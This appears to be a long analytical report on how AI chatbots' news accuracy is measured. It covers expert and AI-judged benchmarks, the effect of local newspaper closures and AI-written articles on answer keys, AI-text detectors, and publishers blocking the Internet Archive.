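The company Forum AI has tried to use expert judgement without having experts spend hours marking. Its *Introducing NewsBench* describes an audit of four chatbots with 3,136 prompts and 12,542 replies. Former cabinet members, economists, journalists and national security veterans from both US parties first defined what a good reply looks like. Forum AI then adjusted a set of AI judges until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time, and used them to mark the replies.

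About 30% of the replies contained at least one factual error. ChatGPT had the lowest rate, at 9%, followed by Gemini at 25%, Claude at 41% and Grok at 43%. Almost a quarter of the replies failed a check for political neutrality, and about 15% cited a state-controlled foreign outlet. In one error, Claude attributed two quotations to Representative Raúl Grijalva, who had died months earlier. NPR, the US public radio network, had attributed them to Adelita Grijalva.

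The labels are therefore partly circular, because AI judges apply standards that people set. The judges agree with the experts in 86% of cases, and the remaining 14% is larger than ChatGPT's entire error rate of 9%. That error rate is too low if the judges mostly miss errors and too high if they mostly flag errors that aren't there, and the agreement rate doesn't show which is true. Using AI judges lets Forum AI repeat the test whenever a new model appears, and it plans to keep adding prompts and models. The EBU acknowledges that it cannot yet do this, because its method depends so heavily on journalists' time.

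The three tests rank the chatbots differently. Google's models did well on the BBC questions, but Gemini came last in the EBU study. ChatGPT leads in NewsBench, but GPT-5 was fifth of six on the BBC questions. The tests used different versions of the chatbots and measured different things, so none of these rankings is strong evidence of a chatbot's general reliability.

### A stake in the verdict

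News organisations have a stake in how chatbots are judged, because people who get their news from an assistant may never visit the site that reported it. The EBU uses the same document to report its results and to ask for more control over how AI companies use its members' work, for prominent links to the original articles, and for regulators to consider how easily people can find public broadcasters' content. The BBC had threatened legal action against Perplexity, whose assistant was one of the four its journalists marked. Evidence that chatbots are unreliable supports both the EBU's requests and the BBC's position in that dispute. Publishers also have a direct interest in two of the five criteria, sourcing and editorialisation.

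The study's method partly answers this objection. The journalists did not see the assistants' names, and the EBU did not pick questions to trap the assistants. It also published its definitions and counts, so readers can see that Gemini had the smallest share of replies with significant factual inaccuracies. Nor do the results closely follow the broadcasters' interests. Perplexity had the fewest significant issues, and the BBC reported that, by its own journalists' marks, the share of replies with significant issues had fallen from 51% in its earlier study, published in February 2025, to 37%.

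A later test by a public broadcaster favoured the chatbots. In 2026 NPR, which had taken part in the EBU study, worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, to put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). After Russia shelled the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra monastery in June, for example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed it, and every chatbot spotted the falsehood. Huo (2026) reported for NPR in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that chatbots mostly debunked such claims and did better than search engines. This looks very different from GPT-5's 19% on the altered BBC questions. Well-known propaganda is probably easier to catch than a small change to a detail in one article, because other people have already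 written about the propaganda.

Forum AI's NewsBench provides a rough outside check. It found a factual error in 30% of replies, which is between the EBU journalists' figures of 17% for significant factual inaccuracies and 48% for inaccuracies of any size. This is weak support for the broadcasters' figures, because the tests differ in their questions, chatbots and standards, and Forum AI's founders include former journalists, but it gives no sign that the broadcasters exaggerated the factual errors. The objection is stronger against the headline figure of 45%, which is based largely on sourcing problems. An outside group could resolve much of the doubt by re-marking a random sample of the same replies.

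The objection hardly applies to using BBC articles as an answer key. The BBC had no part in the test by Suzgun and colleagues and has not endorsed it. Its reporters wrote the articles for their usual readers, so they had no opportunity to help or harm a particular chatbot.

### Who pays the broadcasters

The BBC depends on a licence fee that British households pay to watch television. Its 2025/26 annual report says 94% of adults use the BBC in an average month, but its chair, Samir Shah, said that fewer than 80% of households contribute. According to Advanced Television's *BBC* (2026), the corporation needs to save £500 million by 2028/29 and in June announced about £160 million of those savings in its news, nations and content divisions. All six services that supplied labels for the February test serve audiences outside Britain, who do not pay the fee. That could make them easier to cut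 than programmes for viewers at home.

The BBC's royal charter, which sets out how it is governed and funded, expires at the end of 2027. In October 2026 a committee of MPs warned that without change the BBC faces "managed decline" (UK Parliament, *BBC Royal Charter Review*, 2026). The committee wants a lower licence fee that covers more than television (Moss, *BBC licence fee costs should reduce and cover more than TV*, 2026). Two options under discussion are a levy on every household and a fee for people who subscribe to streaming services (Timson, *Can Andy Burnham solve the BBC's funding fix?*, 2026). The research company Ampere Analysis estimates that including streaming at the current price would raise another £1.6 billion a year, more than three times the savings target (Priestley, *Adding streaming to the licence fee could give BBC additional £1.6 billion*, 2026).

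None of this is settled. Hibbs (2026), in *PM says BBC licence fee must be 'fair to everyone'*, reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs on 30 November that "we haven't made a decision", and that a petition prompted by the streaming proposal had reached 600,000 signatures. The US government also opposes the change, according to the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *US Opposes Proposed Overhaul of BBC Funding* (2026).

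In July 2025 the US Congress cancelled about $1.1 billion that it had approved for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, the main channel for federal money to public radio and television, and the corporation began to close down. NPR, which gets most of its money from stations, sponsors and donors, was still able to test chatbots a year later. Many small local stations relied much more on the grants, often in places that are also losing their commercial newspapers.

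Further cuts to public broadcasting would harm its role as examiner more than its role as answer key. Using published articles as labels adds no cost for the broadcaster, so the BBC can supply an answer key for as long as it publishes in the language concerned. Marking AI answers, however, takes journalists away from reporting, and a newsroom that is losing staff can stop doing it without its audience noticing.

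## Newspaper closures in Illinois and the events left unrecorded

In June 2026 Paddock Publications closed more than a dozen newspapers, including Monday's Pub in Anna, a town in southern Illinois. Closures in 2026 left five counties in the region with essentially no local journalism, along a 130-mile stretch from Alexander County in the west to Edwards County in the east, according to Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026). The initiative is part of Northwestern University's Medill School of Journalism, which publishes a yearly count of American news outlets.

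Medill's 2024 report found that Illinois had lost 86% of its journalists since 2005, the largest percentage decline of any state (NPR Illinois, *As newspapers close across the U.S., study finds Illinois is hard hit*, 2024). *Illinois newspaper's downturn pushes out prodigy* (Dudley, 2026) describes three years of mergers, layoffs and shutdowns in the region.

The *Southern Illinoisan*, a regional daily that still publishes from Marion, has three news reporters for an area that the Local News Initiative compares to Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. Molly Parker, who used to work there, says that nobody routinely gets to places such as Cairo, in Alexander County. Cairo's city council still votes, and a clerk presumably records the result. But if no reporter covers the vote, a test maker has no article to turn into a question.

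### What Medill counted

Medill counted 170 newspapers nationwide that closed or merged between July 2025 and August 2026. Illinois lost 30, followed by Iowa with 15. About 5,400 newspapers remain, down from nearly 9,000 in 2004. The number of news deserts, counties with no locally based source of news, rose by 26 to 238. That was the largest one-year increase in at least five years.

The price of newsprint rose by nearly 18% in a year, and analysts expect newspaper revenue to fall by about 5% in 2026. Traffic to local papers' websites has dropped by half, according to Editor and Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026). The ten largest newspaper companies accounted for less than a tenth of the closures (Fischer, *Local TV's chokehold makes newspapers look competitive*, 2026). Most of the closed papers belonged to midsize private chains or small independent owners.

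Whether closures are speeding up is less certain. Fischer compares the 170 with 148 in the previous year's report, a rise of about 15%. But the 170 closures cover July 2025 to August 2026, which may be as long as 14 months, and that would be a rate of about 146 a year. The earlier figure is also unclear, since Local News Initiative's *The State of Local News 2025* (2025) gives only "more than 130". The increase in news deserts is better evidence that local news is declining, because it does not depend on how many months of closures Medill counted.

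US newspapers are also losing jobs, with 78,800 in December 2025, 8% fewer than a year earlier, according to preliminary federal figures in *The lost newspaper jobs of 2025*. The count leaves out online outlets that are not newspapers and includes all newspaper employees, of whom journalists are a small part. Citing Medill's 2025 report, The Gazette, an Iowa newspaper, said 29% of nearly 42,000 working journalists were at newspapers. That is about 12,000 people, at a time when the industry had some 91,550 jobs.

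Rebuild Local News' *New Local Journalist Index Reveals 2026 Data on Local News Crisis* gives a national average of 7.8 "local journalist equivalents" per 100,000 residents, compared with roughly 40 in 2002. The estimate uses media-monitoring company Muck Rack's database and accounts for how often people publish, what area they cover and whether they work part-time. At the average rate, a county of 5,000 people, roughly the size of Alexander County, would have 0.4 of a journalist equivalent. The index was 8.2 a year earlier, but its makers have since changed the method and advise caution in comparing the two years.

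New outlets make up for some of the losses. Medill's researchers identified 287 local news startups between 2022 and 2026, including about 75 in the past year (Local News Initiative, *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report*, 2026). Most of the startups are in cities, while the closures have hit rural areas hardest. An exception is Southern Illinois Source, a nonprofit newsroom that opened in October 2026, where professionals and paid students work together (Quick, *Southern Illinois Source injects hope into dragging downstate news landscape*, 2026). It started with a $100,000 grant, which might pay one or two full-time reporters for a year.

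Cities can lose their newspapers too. The *Blade*, the daily newspaper of Toledo, Ohio, plans to stop publishing on 31 December 2026 and lay off 116 people, according to Editor and Publisher's *Toledo Blade files notice of Dec. 31 closure* (2026). Medill's count ended too early to include it. Counting by county can also hide smaller gaps, because a county with one local outlet is not classed as a news desert even if most of its towns get no coverage.

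These figures cover only the United States, and other countries pay for local reporting differently. In Britain, the BBC has used licence-fee money since 2018 to fund reporters at other news organisations who cover local councils. A British newspaper that loses advertising can therefore still send a reporter to council meetings, as long as the BBC can afford to fund the post.

### Which labels go first

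An event is likely to stay on record if many people outside the area want to know about it. When a state elects a governor, national newspapers, television networks and the parties all follow the count, so the label would survive the closure of any one newsroom. A town council vote on water charges, a county court trial, a minor road accident or a dispute over a few dozen ballots in a county election may have had only one reporter covering it, or none. Test makers would lose labels for these local events first.

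For 77% of US counties, the Local Journalist Index found no education story from the first three months of 2026 that named a local community. The share was 76% for health, 77% for the environment and 82% for transport. For most counties, a test maker using the same articles could not have written any questions about a local school board.

The true gaps are probably somewhat smaller than the study found. It began with 4.2 million articles and kept only the 181,949, or about 4%, that had a confirmed link to a particular place. Any local article that the filter missed, or that appeared only in print, would not have been counted. AI also helped sort the articles by subject and may have sorted some incorrectly. Rebuild Local News campaigns for public support for local journalism, so it has an interest in finding a shortage. But the filter would have to be very poor to account for gaps in three-quarters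 of all counties.

Crime also makes up more of the coverage that remains. In counties with fewer than five journalist equivalents per 100,000 people, nearly one local article in five is about crime and justice, a share roughly 50% higher than in counties with more journalists. This is probably because crime is easy to cover, as police forces send out their own announcements. Questions written from such coverage would lean towards crime, and many of their labels would depend on the police account.

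These closures would hardly affect current tests, which include few local questions. LiveNewsBench starts from events that Wikipedia's volunteers consider important, and Daily Oracle draws mainly on five large American outlets, so a closure in Anna removes no questions from either. But anyone who later wants to know whether a chatbot gives people in Anna correct answers about their own town will have less to check it against. Part of that loss is permanent, because nobody can go back and attend a meeting that went unreported. Historians still use what reporters wrote while following Abraham Lincoln around Illinois during his 1858 Senate campaign.

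### How missing questions raise a score

Suppose that people ask a chatbot 1,000 questions about recent events, 800 of them national and 200 local. The chatbot answers 95% of the national questions correctly and 70% of the local ones. If *s* is the local share, *N* the accuracy on national questions and *L* the accuracy on local ones, its overall accuracy is:

Accuracy = (1 − *s*) × *N* + *s* × *L* = 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%

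Suppose the local newspapers close, so the test makers have no labels for the 200 local questions and leave them out. The score rises to 95%, although the chatbot has not changed and people still ask it the same questions. Statisticians call this a selection effect because whether a question gets into the test depends on something that also affects how hard it is. The error is *s* × (*N* − *L*), which here is 0.2 × 25, or 5 points.

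A selection effect can also change which of two models ranks higher. In the next table, Model A is the chatbot just described. Model B scores slightly lower than Model A on national questions (93%) but much higher on local ones (85%).

| Questions in the test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 800 national, 200 local | 90.0% | 91.4% |
| 800 national, 100 local | 92.2% | 92.1% |
| 800 national, none local | 95.0% | 93.0% |

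Model B does better than the other model on the full set of questions, but worse once half of the local ones are gone. If the labels disappeared over several years, both models would also seem to improve.

The 25-point gap is invented for the example, and nobody seems to have measured the real one. The BBC study by Suzgun and colleagues suggests that there is a gap, because the chatbots did worse on local, transport and education news in every language. The real gap may be much smaller. If it were 11 points, about as large as the one between Hindi and the other languages in that study, dropping the local questions would raise the score by about 2 points, not 5. If chatbots answered local questions as well as national ones, dropping them would not change the score.

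Local questions could instead look easy. A question about a small town may have only one relevant page on the web, with nothing to contradict it, and a chatbot that finds the page will probably give the answer in the key. This would apply only to questions about events that somebody had written about.

### Why a few hundred questions are not enough

A test needs only a few hundred questions, as the sample-size calculation for LiveNewsBench showed. National news could supply that many every week, even if local newspapers close.

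A test maker can still get local questions. The 238 news deserts are fewer than one in twelve of the roughly 3,100 US counties, and most have few inhabitants. Local papers elsewhere could supply a few hundred questions about councils and courts, which the test maker could weight to match the share of local questions in real use. With 180 national questions and only 20 local ones, weighted 80 to 20, Model A's expected score would return to 90%, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Even with that margin, this is better than a more precise estimate of 95% that leaves out local questions.

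Weighting works only if the local questions in the test resemble the missing ones. Questions from towns that still have a newspaper may be easier because the chatbot can search the newspaper's website. In a county without a newspaper, the chatbot may have to rely on old web pages or Facebook posts, or guess. Its accuracy is probably lowest in those counties, which also have the fewest labels to check it against. Adding questions from counties with newspapers would reduce the margin of error but would not correct this bias.

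More articles also do not always mean more evidence that a label is correct. When several newsrooms send their own reporters to an event, one can expose another's mistake. If two reporters each get a vote total wrong 5% of the time, for unrelated reasons, both will be wrong only 0.25% of the time. If the second newsroom instead repeats the first one's story, both will be wrong 5% of the time, even though a web search finds two reports that agree.

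Local television shows how this can happen. Medill's 2026 report counts 678 separate television newsrooms, treating stations that share a newsroom and broadcast the same coverage as one. The ten largest owners control 75% of the commercial newsrooms, and at least ten newsrooms had disappeared through mergers by October. Fischer also cites University of Delaware research that found duplicated content in 39% of US television markets in 2019.

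Indianapolis used to have more independent newsrooms than most places. Terry Heifetz, who produced television news there around 2000, remembers four viable television newsrooms, two print newsrooms and some good radio stations, according to Local News Initiative's *Consolidation City* (2026). Mergers have since reduced the number of television newsrooms. A test maker who requires two sources for each label could still find two Indianapolis stations reporting the same figure, but would have to check whether they share a newsroom before counting them as two sources.

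The same caution applies to some of the remedies. Southern Illinois Source gives its stories to other outlets across the state, which is a sensible way for an outlet with a small budget to reach readers. It also records events that would otherwise go unrecorded. But if twenty newspapers print one of its stories, they still provide only one independent observation of the event.

### Reading the minutes instead

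A second objection is that AI can do without reporters. Many councils post their minutes or recordings online, and courts keep files. A language model could read all of them and label every vote and judgment. That would cover more than newspapers ever did, because Illinois has thousands of local governments and most of their meetings took place without a journalist even in good years.

This would be an improvement for some questions. A council's minutes record a vote more directly than a newspaper's summary of them, just as the Ukrainian parliament's notice was better evidence than a report based on one member's Telegram channel. A person could also check such a label quickly if the model cited the page of the minutes or the timestamp in the recording.

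Some newsrooms have tried parts of this. In 2023 the Associated Press worked with Michigan Radio, a public broadcaster, on software that transcribes recordings of city council meetings and alerts reporters to chosen keywords. The software helps reporters find stories in meetings they had no time to attend. Finding stories this way is easier than writing an answer key, because a reporter can ignore a false alert, while a mistake in the key counts against every model that gives the right answer.

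Official records of local meetings can be sparse and slow to appear. The Illinois Open Meetings Act requires public bodies to keep minutes that list who was present, summarise the discussion and record any votes. It requires audio or video recordings only of closed meetings, and the public generally cannot hear them, so a small town may have no recordings of its open meetings. The council has 30 days to approve its minutes, or until its second regular meeting afterwards if that is later. If a council meets once a month, a test label based on its minutes could take about two months to appear, while a reporter at the meeting could have published the result that evening.

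Even a complete record covers only part of an event:

| Event | Record made without a reporter | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A council votes to repair a road | Minutes with the vote | Whether anyone repaired the road |
| A defendant pleads guilty | Charge, plea and sentence | Evidence that no trial tested |
| Two cars collide | Police crash report | Witnesses whom the police did not interview |
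| Candidates dispute a county election | Certified vote totals | What happened at the polling place |

Even a model that reads these documents perfectly can supply labels only for what is in the middle column. That makes "How did the council vote?" a good test question, but it rules out "Did the town repair the road?", which is probably closer to what residents would ask. To answer that, someone has to go and look, as Parker and two colleagues did in 2024 when they reported on farming and flooding in Alexander County.

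Official records also come from people with a stake in the events. The mayor's staff may write the summary of a meeting at which residents criticised the mayor, and a police report gives the police version of an arrest. A reporter can ask the other side for its account, but a model that has only the file can at best detect that this account is missing. Test makers could name the source in the question, for example by asking how many votes the minutes record. The label would then be correct even if the minutes were wrong, but the test would measure whether a chatbot can find a document rather than whether it can find out what happened.

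If a model transcribes the recording and writes the label, the label is also partly circular. Speech recognition often gets unusual names wrong, and a local answer key would contain many such names. A second model working from the same transcript would repeat the mistake, so a person would have to listen to the passage. Checking a recorded vote this way takes a few minutes and needs no training in journalism. A disputed election in a county without a newspaper would be harder to check, because the person might have only the official totals and the candidates' own statements.

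## AI-written newspaper articles and circular answer keys

Many newspapers that stay open have fewer reporters than before, and some fill part of the space with text from language models. Test makers get no answers from a newspaper that has closed, but they can still draw a question and an answer from an AI-written article. The answer key doesn't show which answers are based on a reporter's work.

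### The audit of 1,500 American newspapers

In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) started from a list of 6,175 newspaper websites and kept the 1,528 with a working RSS feed, a machine-readable list of a site's latest articles. About twice a week from 15 June to 15 September 2025, they downloaded up to 50 recent articles from each site, 186,507 in all. They ran every article through Pangram, a commercial program trained to tell human writing from AI writing. Pangram scores each segment of a text, then labels the whole article as human-written, mixed or AI-generated. It labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and about 4% mixed, or roughly 9% together. "Mixed" means only that some passages look human and others do not, so the label does not show what the reporter used the model for.

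False alarms can explain very little of this. Pangram flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces (0.1%) that three national newspapers had published before December 2022, when ChatGPT was new or not yet out. At that rate, about 170 of the 17,059 flagged articles would be human work. Several Pangram Labs employees co-wrote the audit, and the company sells the detector, so an outside check is useful. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, found a false-alarm rate of 0.08%.

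It is harder to say how much AI text the detector missed. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) describes a standard correction, which other researchers have applied to Pangram's labels:

True share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The audit's figure of 9.1% is more likely to be too low than too high. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the true share is 9.3% if Pangram catches 97% of AI text and 11.3% if it catches 80%.

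The total is also more reliable than the label on any one article. Russell and colleagues ran 1,000 of the articles through another detector, GPTZero. It labeled as human 108 of the 500 articles that Pangram had labeled AI-generated, and labeled as AI-generated 10 of the 500 that Pangram had labeled human. If these results are weighted to the whole sample, leaving out mixed articles, GPTZero would have flagged about 5.9%, close to Pangram's 5.2%, but many of the flagged articles would have been different.

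AI use varied widely between newspapers. Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles in papers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% in smaller ones. Among the smaller papers, the average rate per paper was 8.5% but the median was 2.9%, so a minority of heavy users accounts for much of the difference. Two chains, Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, had rates above 15%, while Hearst's papers were below 1%. The rate was highest for articles about weather (28%), science and technology (16%) and health (12%), and lower for crime (5%) and war (4%). Among articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish, the rate was 31%.

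Newspapers seldom tell readers about their use of AI. In a sample of 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, only seven disclosed it.

The share has probably risen since, though nobody has repeated the count in the same way. The project's website, AI News Audit (2025), added articles up to 12 June 2026 and re-scored the whole collection with a newer version of Pangram, but the announcement gave no new overall percentage. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on 1,000 news articles and opinion pieces from November 2026, and Pangram flagged 188 of them. The sample was chosen for that comparison, so 19% is not an estimate for newspapers in general. Semafor, a news site, counted 310 guest columns in three national newspapers over a month in the summer of 2026. Pangram rated 10 of them as at least 80% AI and another 40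 as partly AI, according to beSpacific's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026). A year earlier, Russell and colleagues had found AI text in 4.5% of opinion pieces in the same papers, but their figure included staff columnists, who hardly use AI.

### AI-written does not mean false

A reporter can attend a meeting, give a language model the notes, check the draft and publish an accurate article that Pangram flags as AI-written. A newspaper can also use a model to translate a human reporter's story into Spanish, and Russell and colleagues suspect this partly explains the high rate in other languages. In both cases a person observed the event, and a label taken from the article is as reliable as the reporter's notes.

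On average, though, the flagged articles were less accurate. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles of each kind by hand and found at least one false or invented claim in 41 of the AI-generated articles and 5 of the human-written ones. But human-written articles were far more common. In the full sample, about 2% of all articles would be AI-generated with an error (5.2% × 41%), and about 4.5% would be human-written with an error (91% × 5%). With only 100 human-written articles checked, the second figure could be anywhere from 2% to 10%. Most newspaper errors in an answer key probably still come from people.

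The errors in the AI-generated articles included invented quotations, which are hard for readers to spot. Suncoast News, a Florida newspaper, reported on a board of commissioners meeting and quoted a speaker named Koulianos as saying, "We're not trying to silence anyone." Russell and colleagues could not find most of the article's quotations in the meeting transcript. Many resembled something a speaker had said, but the wording was different.

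Pangram only inferred that a model wrote the Suncoast article, and careless reporters misquoted people long before ChatGPT. But the writer of a syndicated summer reading list that the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed in May 2025 admitted using AI. Ten of the fifteen books on the list did not exist. Tobitt's *AI in journalism* (2026), a running list of AI mishaps kept by the trade magazine Press Gazette, includes cases from the Mississippi Free Press to the *New York Times*.

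### How a label becomes circular

Another error from the audit shows how AI output can pass through a whole test. The *Advocate-Messenger* of Danville, Kentucky, ran an article about its own history, and Pangram labelled the article AI-generated. The article says the paper is printed five days a week, but it is printed twice a week.

Suppose a pipeline like the one behind LiveNewsBench uses this article. A language model writes the question "How many days a week does the *Advocate-Messenger* appear in print?" and records "five" as the label. It then checks the label by answering the question again from the same article, gets "five" and keeps the question. A chatbot under test that finds the article online answers "five", and a marking model gives it the point. Another chatbot finds the newspaper's subscription page, answers "two" and loses the point. By then three or four models have handled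 the answer "five", and none has checked it against anything but the article the first one wrote.

The models in this chain don't have to be related, since they only have to read the same page, but the problem may be worse if they are. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, had two models from 2024 write news stories that all contained false claims, then asked models to judge them. GPT-4o accepted 9 of its own 47 stories as true, but only 2 of the 45 by GLM, a Chinese model. GLM accepted 10 of its own and 8 of GPT-4o's, a small difference. The numbers are small and the models are old, so these results are a reason to check with a different developer's model, but they don't prove that models miss their own mistakes. The two models also did worse on local news than on national news. Search results helped them reach a verdict more often, but also led to more wrong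 verdicts.

### How wrong labels can reverse a ranking

Circular labels reward the models that repeat the error, whereas a test maker could tolerate wrong labels that hurt all models equally. In a test of 2,000 yes/no questions, for example, 100 of the labels (5%) might be wrong. Model A is right on 95% of the questions, whether or not the label is correct. Model B is right on 95% of the correctly labelled questions but repeats every wrong label, perhaps because it relies on the same articles as the answer key.

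| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers to the 1,900 correctly labelled questions | 1,805 | 1,805 |
| Right answers to the 100 wrongly labelled questions | 95 | 0 |
| True accuracy | 95% | 90.25% |
| Points given for the 100 wrongly labelled questions | 5 | 100 |
| Measured accuracy | 90.5% | 95.25% |

Model A is better by 4.75 points, and the test reports that it is worse by 4.75 points. If *e* is the share of wrong labels and *r* is the share of those that a model repeats, then on yes/no questions:

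Measured accuracy − true accuracy = *e* × (2*r* − 1)

A model gets the right score only if it happens to repeat half of the wrong labels. Its score is too low if it repeats fewer than half and too high if it repeats more. Adding questions from the same sources does not help, because the formula does not include the number of questions.

Five per cent is a high rate for label errors that come from newspapers. Suppose each article contains 20 facts that could become labels, and that errors occur independently. For 41% of AI-generated articles to contain at least one error, about 2.6% of their facts must be wrong, compared with about 0.3% in human-written articles. Across the mix of newspapers in the audit, that is roughly 0.4% of labels. The true rate may be higher, since errors tend to cluster, as they did in the Suncoast article. Even if 1% of labels were wrong, a model that repeated every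 wrong label would gain only about one point relative to Model A. That is too little to matter in a test with 200 questions, but enough to decide which of two leading models ranks higher in a much larger test.

The risk is greatest when a test draws on a few small newspapers that use AI heavily, as a test of local knowledge might. Tests of national news that use large outlets are much safer for now.

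### Approved outlets and second reports

A list of approved outlets like LiveNewsBench's is useful because AI text is far more common on the open web than in newspapers. The marketing company Graphite sampled English-language articles from Common Crawl and found that about half of the new ones since early 2025 were mainly AI-generated (Axios, 2026, *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*). A list also keeps out sites like London News North, which reported that a school in Enfield, north London, would become apartments for older people. The story seems to have come from a Connecticut newspaper and concerned the American town of Enfield (Tameez, 2026, *A group of AI-generated local news websites*).

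A list of approved outlets doesn't detect AI use inside those outlets. It can also inherit mistakes from the directory it was built from. The newspaper directory that Russell and colleagues started from included the *Argonaut*, which was written entirely by AI under the names of invented reporters. An outlet can also change after a test maker has approved it. Binswanger and Comber-Wilen (2026), in *Are AI bots running these Philadelphia and New Jersey news sites?*, investigated several websites that used to be connected to local papers, including the South Philly Review. Deck (2026) noted in a summary for Nieman Lab that at least three journalists found stories on one of the sites under their names that they had not written. A program that checks only the web address would keep accepting such a site. A strict list also leaves out small papers that are often the only ones reporting on their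 towns.

Requiring two independent reports for each label would catch most fabrications, since a second reporter at the Suncoast meeting would be very unlikely to invent the same quotations. But AI can easily turn one report into two. Prism News uses AI to rewrite other outlets' local reporting in northern Michigan (Howard, 2026, *Michigan's newest newsrooms are AI machines built on others' reporting*). A program that looks for copied sentences might count the original and the rewrite as separate sources.

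The audit suggests that this is already common. Russell and colleagues compared articles with one another and found that Pangram labelled 3.1% of exact duplicates as AI-generated, but 14.3% of near-duplicates. If the near-duplicates are rewritten copies, they can't independently confirm what the original reported.

### Primary documents

Tracing a label to a primary document, such as a transcript, a court file or a company's accounts, is the strongest of these defences. Russell and colleagues exposed the invented quotations this way. It also removes the circularity, because the evidence no longer depends on the article. As with council minutes, though, the record may be missing or incomplete.

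The document may be AI-written too. Pangram found AI text in 48% of the press releases that PR Newswire distributed in June 2026, about twice the share of a year earlier, according to the company's *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written* (Aerts, 2026). This matters less for a figure such as quarterly revenue, which comes from the company's accounts and is the company's responsibility whoever drafted the sentence. It matters more for a quotation, because an executive may have approved words that a model wrote. A test question can be about what the company published, but the release is weak evidence that the executive ever said the words aloud.

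Such quotations also get into articles by human reporters. In the audit, 3.4% of the human-written articles with a quotation long enough to test contained one that Pangram judged to be AI-written. One of these quotations was a statement about a grant for planting trees at schools, printed in the *Calexico Chronicle* in California.

### AI-text detectors

Detectors have become very good at telling AI-generated text from human writing. In tests by Desai and colleagues, the latest version of Pangram caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts and raised no false alarms on 9,687 English texts written by people. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model given a simple instruction, did about as well, with one false alarm. One of the paper's authors works for Pangram Labs, but the comparison does not favour the company's product.

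Price is a small obstacle to checking articles for AI writing. At the average length of the test documents, checking 1,000 articles costs $376 with Pangram and $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Checking the roughly 6,000 articles behind LiveNewsBench would cost about $2,250 with Pangram or $160 with GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with $700 for making the whole benchmark.

Detectors still miss some AI text. Epoch AI, a research group, tested Pangram and two other detectors in July 2026, and The Decoder reported that all three missed far more AI text when a model had imitated a particular author's style. Commercial detectors are also less accurate on passages of fewer than 50 words, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. Many quotations and news briefs are shorter than that.

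A more basic limit is that a detector checks a story's wording and not its facts. If a reporter puts a chatbot's false figure into a sentence of their own, the sentence is still human writing. Desai and colleagues included 50 stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas, and Pangram classified 48 of them as human. Those classifications were correct, but they would not keep a model's factual errors out of an answer key.

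Discarding every flagged article would also remove many accurate ones. If the hand check is typical, about six in ten of the AI-generated articles contain no error. The losses would fall mainly on small papers and Spanish-language papers, so the test would cover a narrower range of events. It would be better to use the detector to decide which labels a person should check first.

### Wikipedia's rules on AI text

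Wikipedia's volunteers choose the events that LiveNewsBench asks about. On 20 March 2026, editors of the English edition adopted a rule against using language models to generate or rewrite article content, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. The previous guideline covered only new articles written from scratch (Adair, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, 2026). Editors may still use a model to translate whole articles, or to suggest corrections to their own writing if the model adds no content (Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*, 2026). In February, the German edition voted 208 to 108 for a broader ban that also covers discussion pages and text that a model has only edited, with exceptions for translation and research (The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*).

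These rules apply to what editors write, not to the sources they cite. A volunteer who read the *Advocate-Messenger* article and summarised it by hand would obey English Wikipedia's rule and still add the wrong printing schedule. Enforcement depends on other volunteers noticing AI text, and 404 Media quotes an account of editors "being overwhelmed" by such cases before the ban. The rule helps LiveNewsBench only a little, because its labels come from the news articles rather than Wikipedia's summaries.

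### Checking the labels that nobody disputes

Test makers usually look for errors in an answer key by checking the answers marked wrong, which is how Braintrust found the mistake about the Dutch election. This method misses circular errors, because models that read the faulty article give the same wrong answer as the key, so the question looks easy and nobody examines it.

To find such errors, a person has to check a random sample of all the labels, including those that every model got right, against evidence from outside the article. If 100 randomly chosen labels are all correct, the test maker can be 95% confident that less than about 3% of the key is wrong, since 0.97 to the power of 100 is about 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 labels. At five minutes each, that is 25 hours, provided every label can be checked against a transcript or official record. Where there is no such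 record, the checker would have to find someone who was there and ask them.

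## News publishers' blocks on the Internet Archive

Checking a label against the article behind it requires a copy of the article as it stood when the test maker used it. The obvious source is the Internet Archive, an American nonprofit library. Its free Wayback Machine has saved dated copies of web pages since 1996 and holds more than a trillion of them. Hundreds of news sites have told the Archive to stop copying their pages because they fear AI companies will take the articles from there without paying.

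### From 241 sites to 382

Andrew Deck and Hanaa' Tameez first reported the blocks in January 2026 for Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism. Their report, summarised in Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026), named The New York Times, The Guardian, the Financial Times and many newspapers in the Gannett chain among those blocking the Archive or limiting its access. They also examined a database of 1,167 news sites compiled by the journalist Ben Welsh. They found that 241 of the sites, in nine countries, had an instruction disallowing at least one of four crawlers (programs that copy web pages) that the reporters had linked to the Archive.

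Most of these sites belonged to USA Today Co., the new name of Gannett. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* quotes the January article as putting the company's share at 87%, while Nieman Lab later put it at about 80%. The 87% figure fits the other numbers better, because the company owned 18% of the sites in Welsh's database, or about 210, and 87% of 241 is also about 210. If that figure is right, nearly every USA Today Co. site in the database had the block, and only about 30 other sites did.

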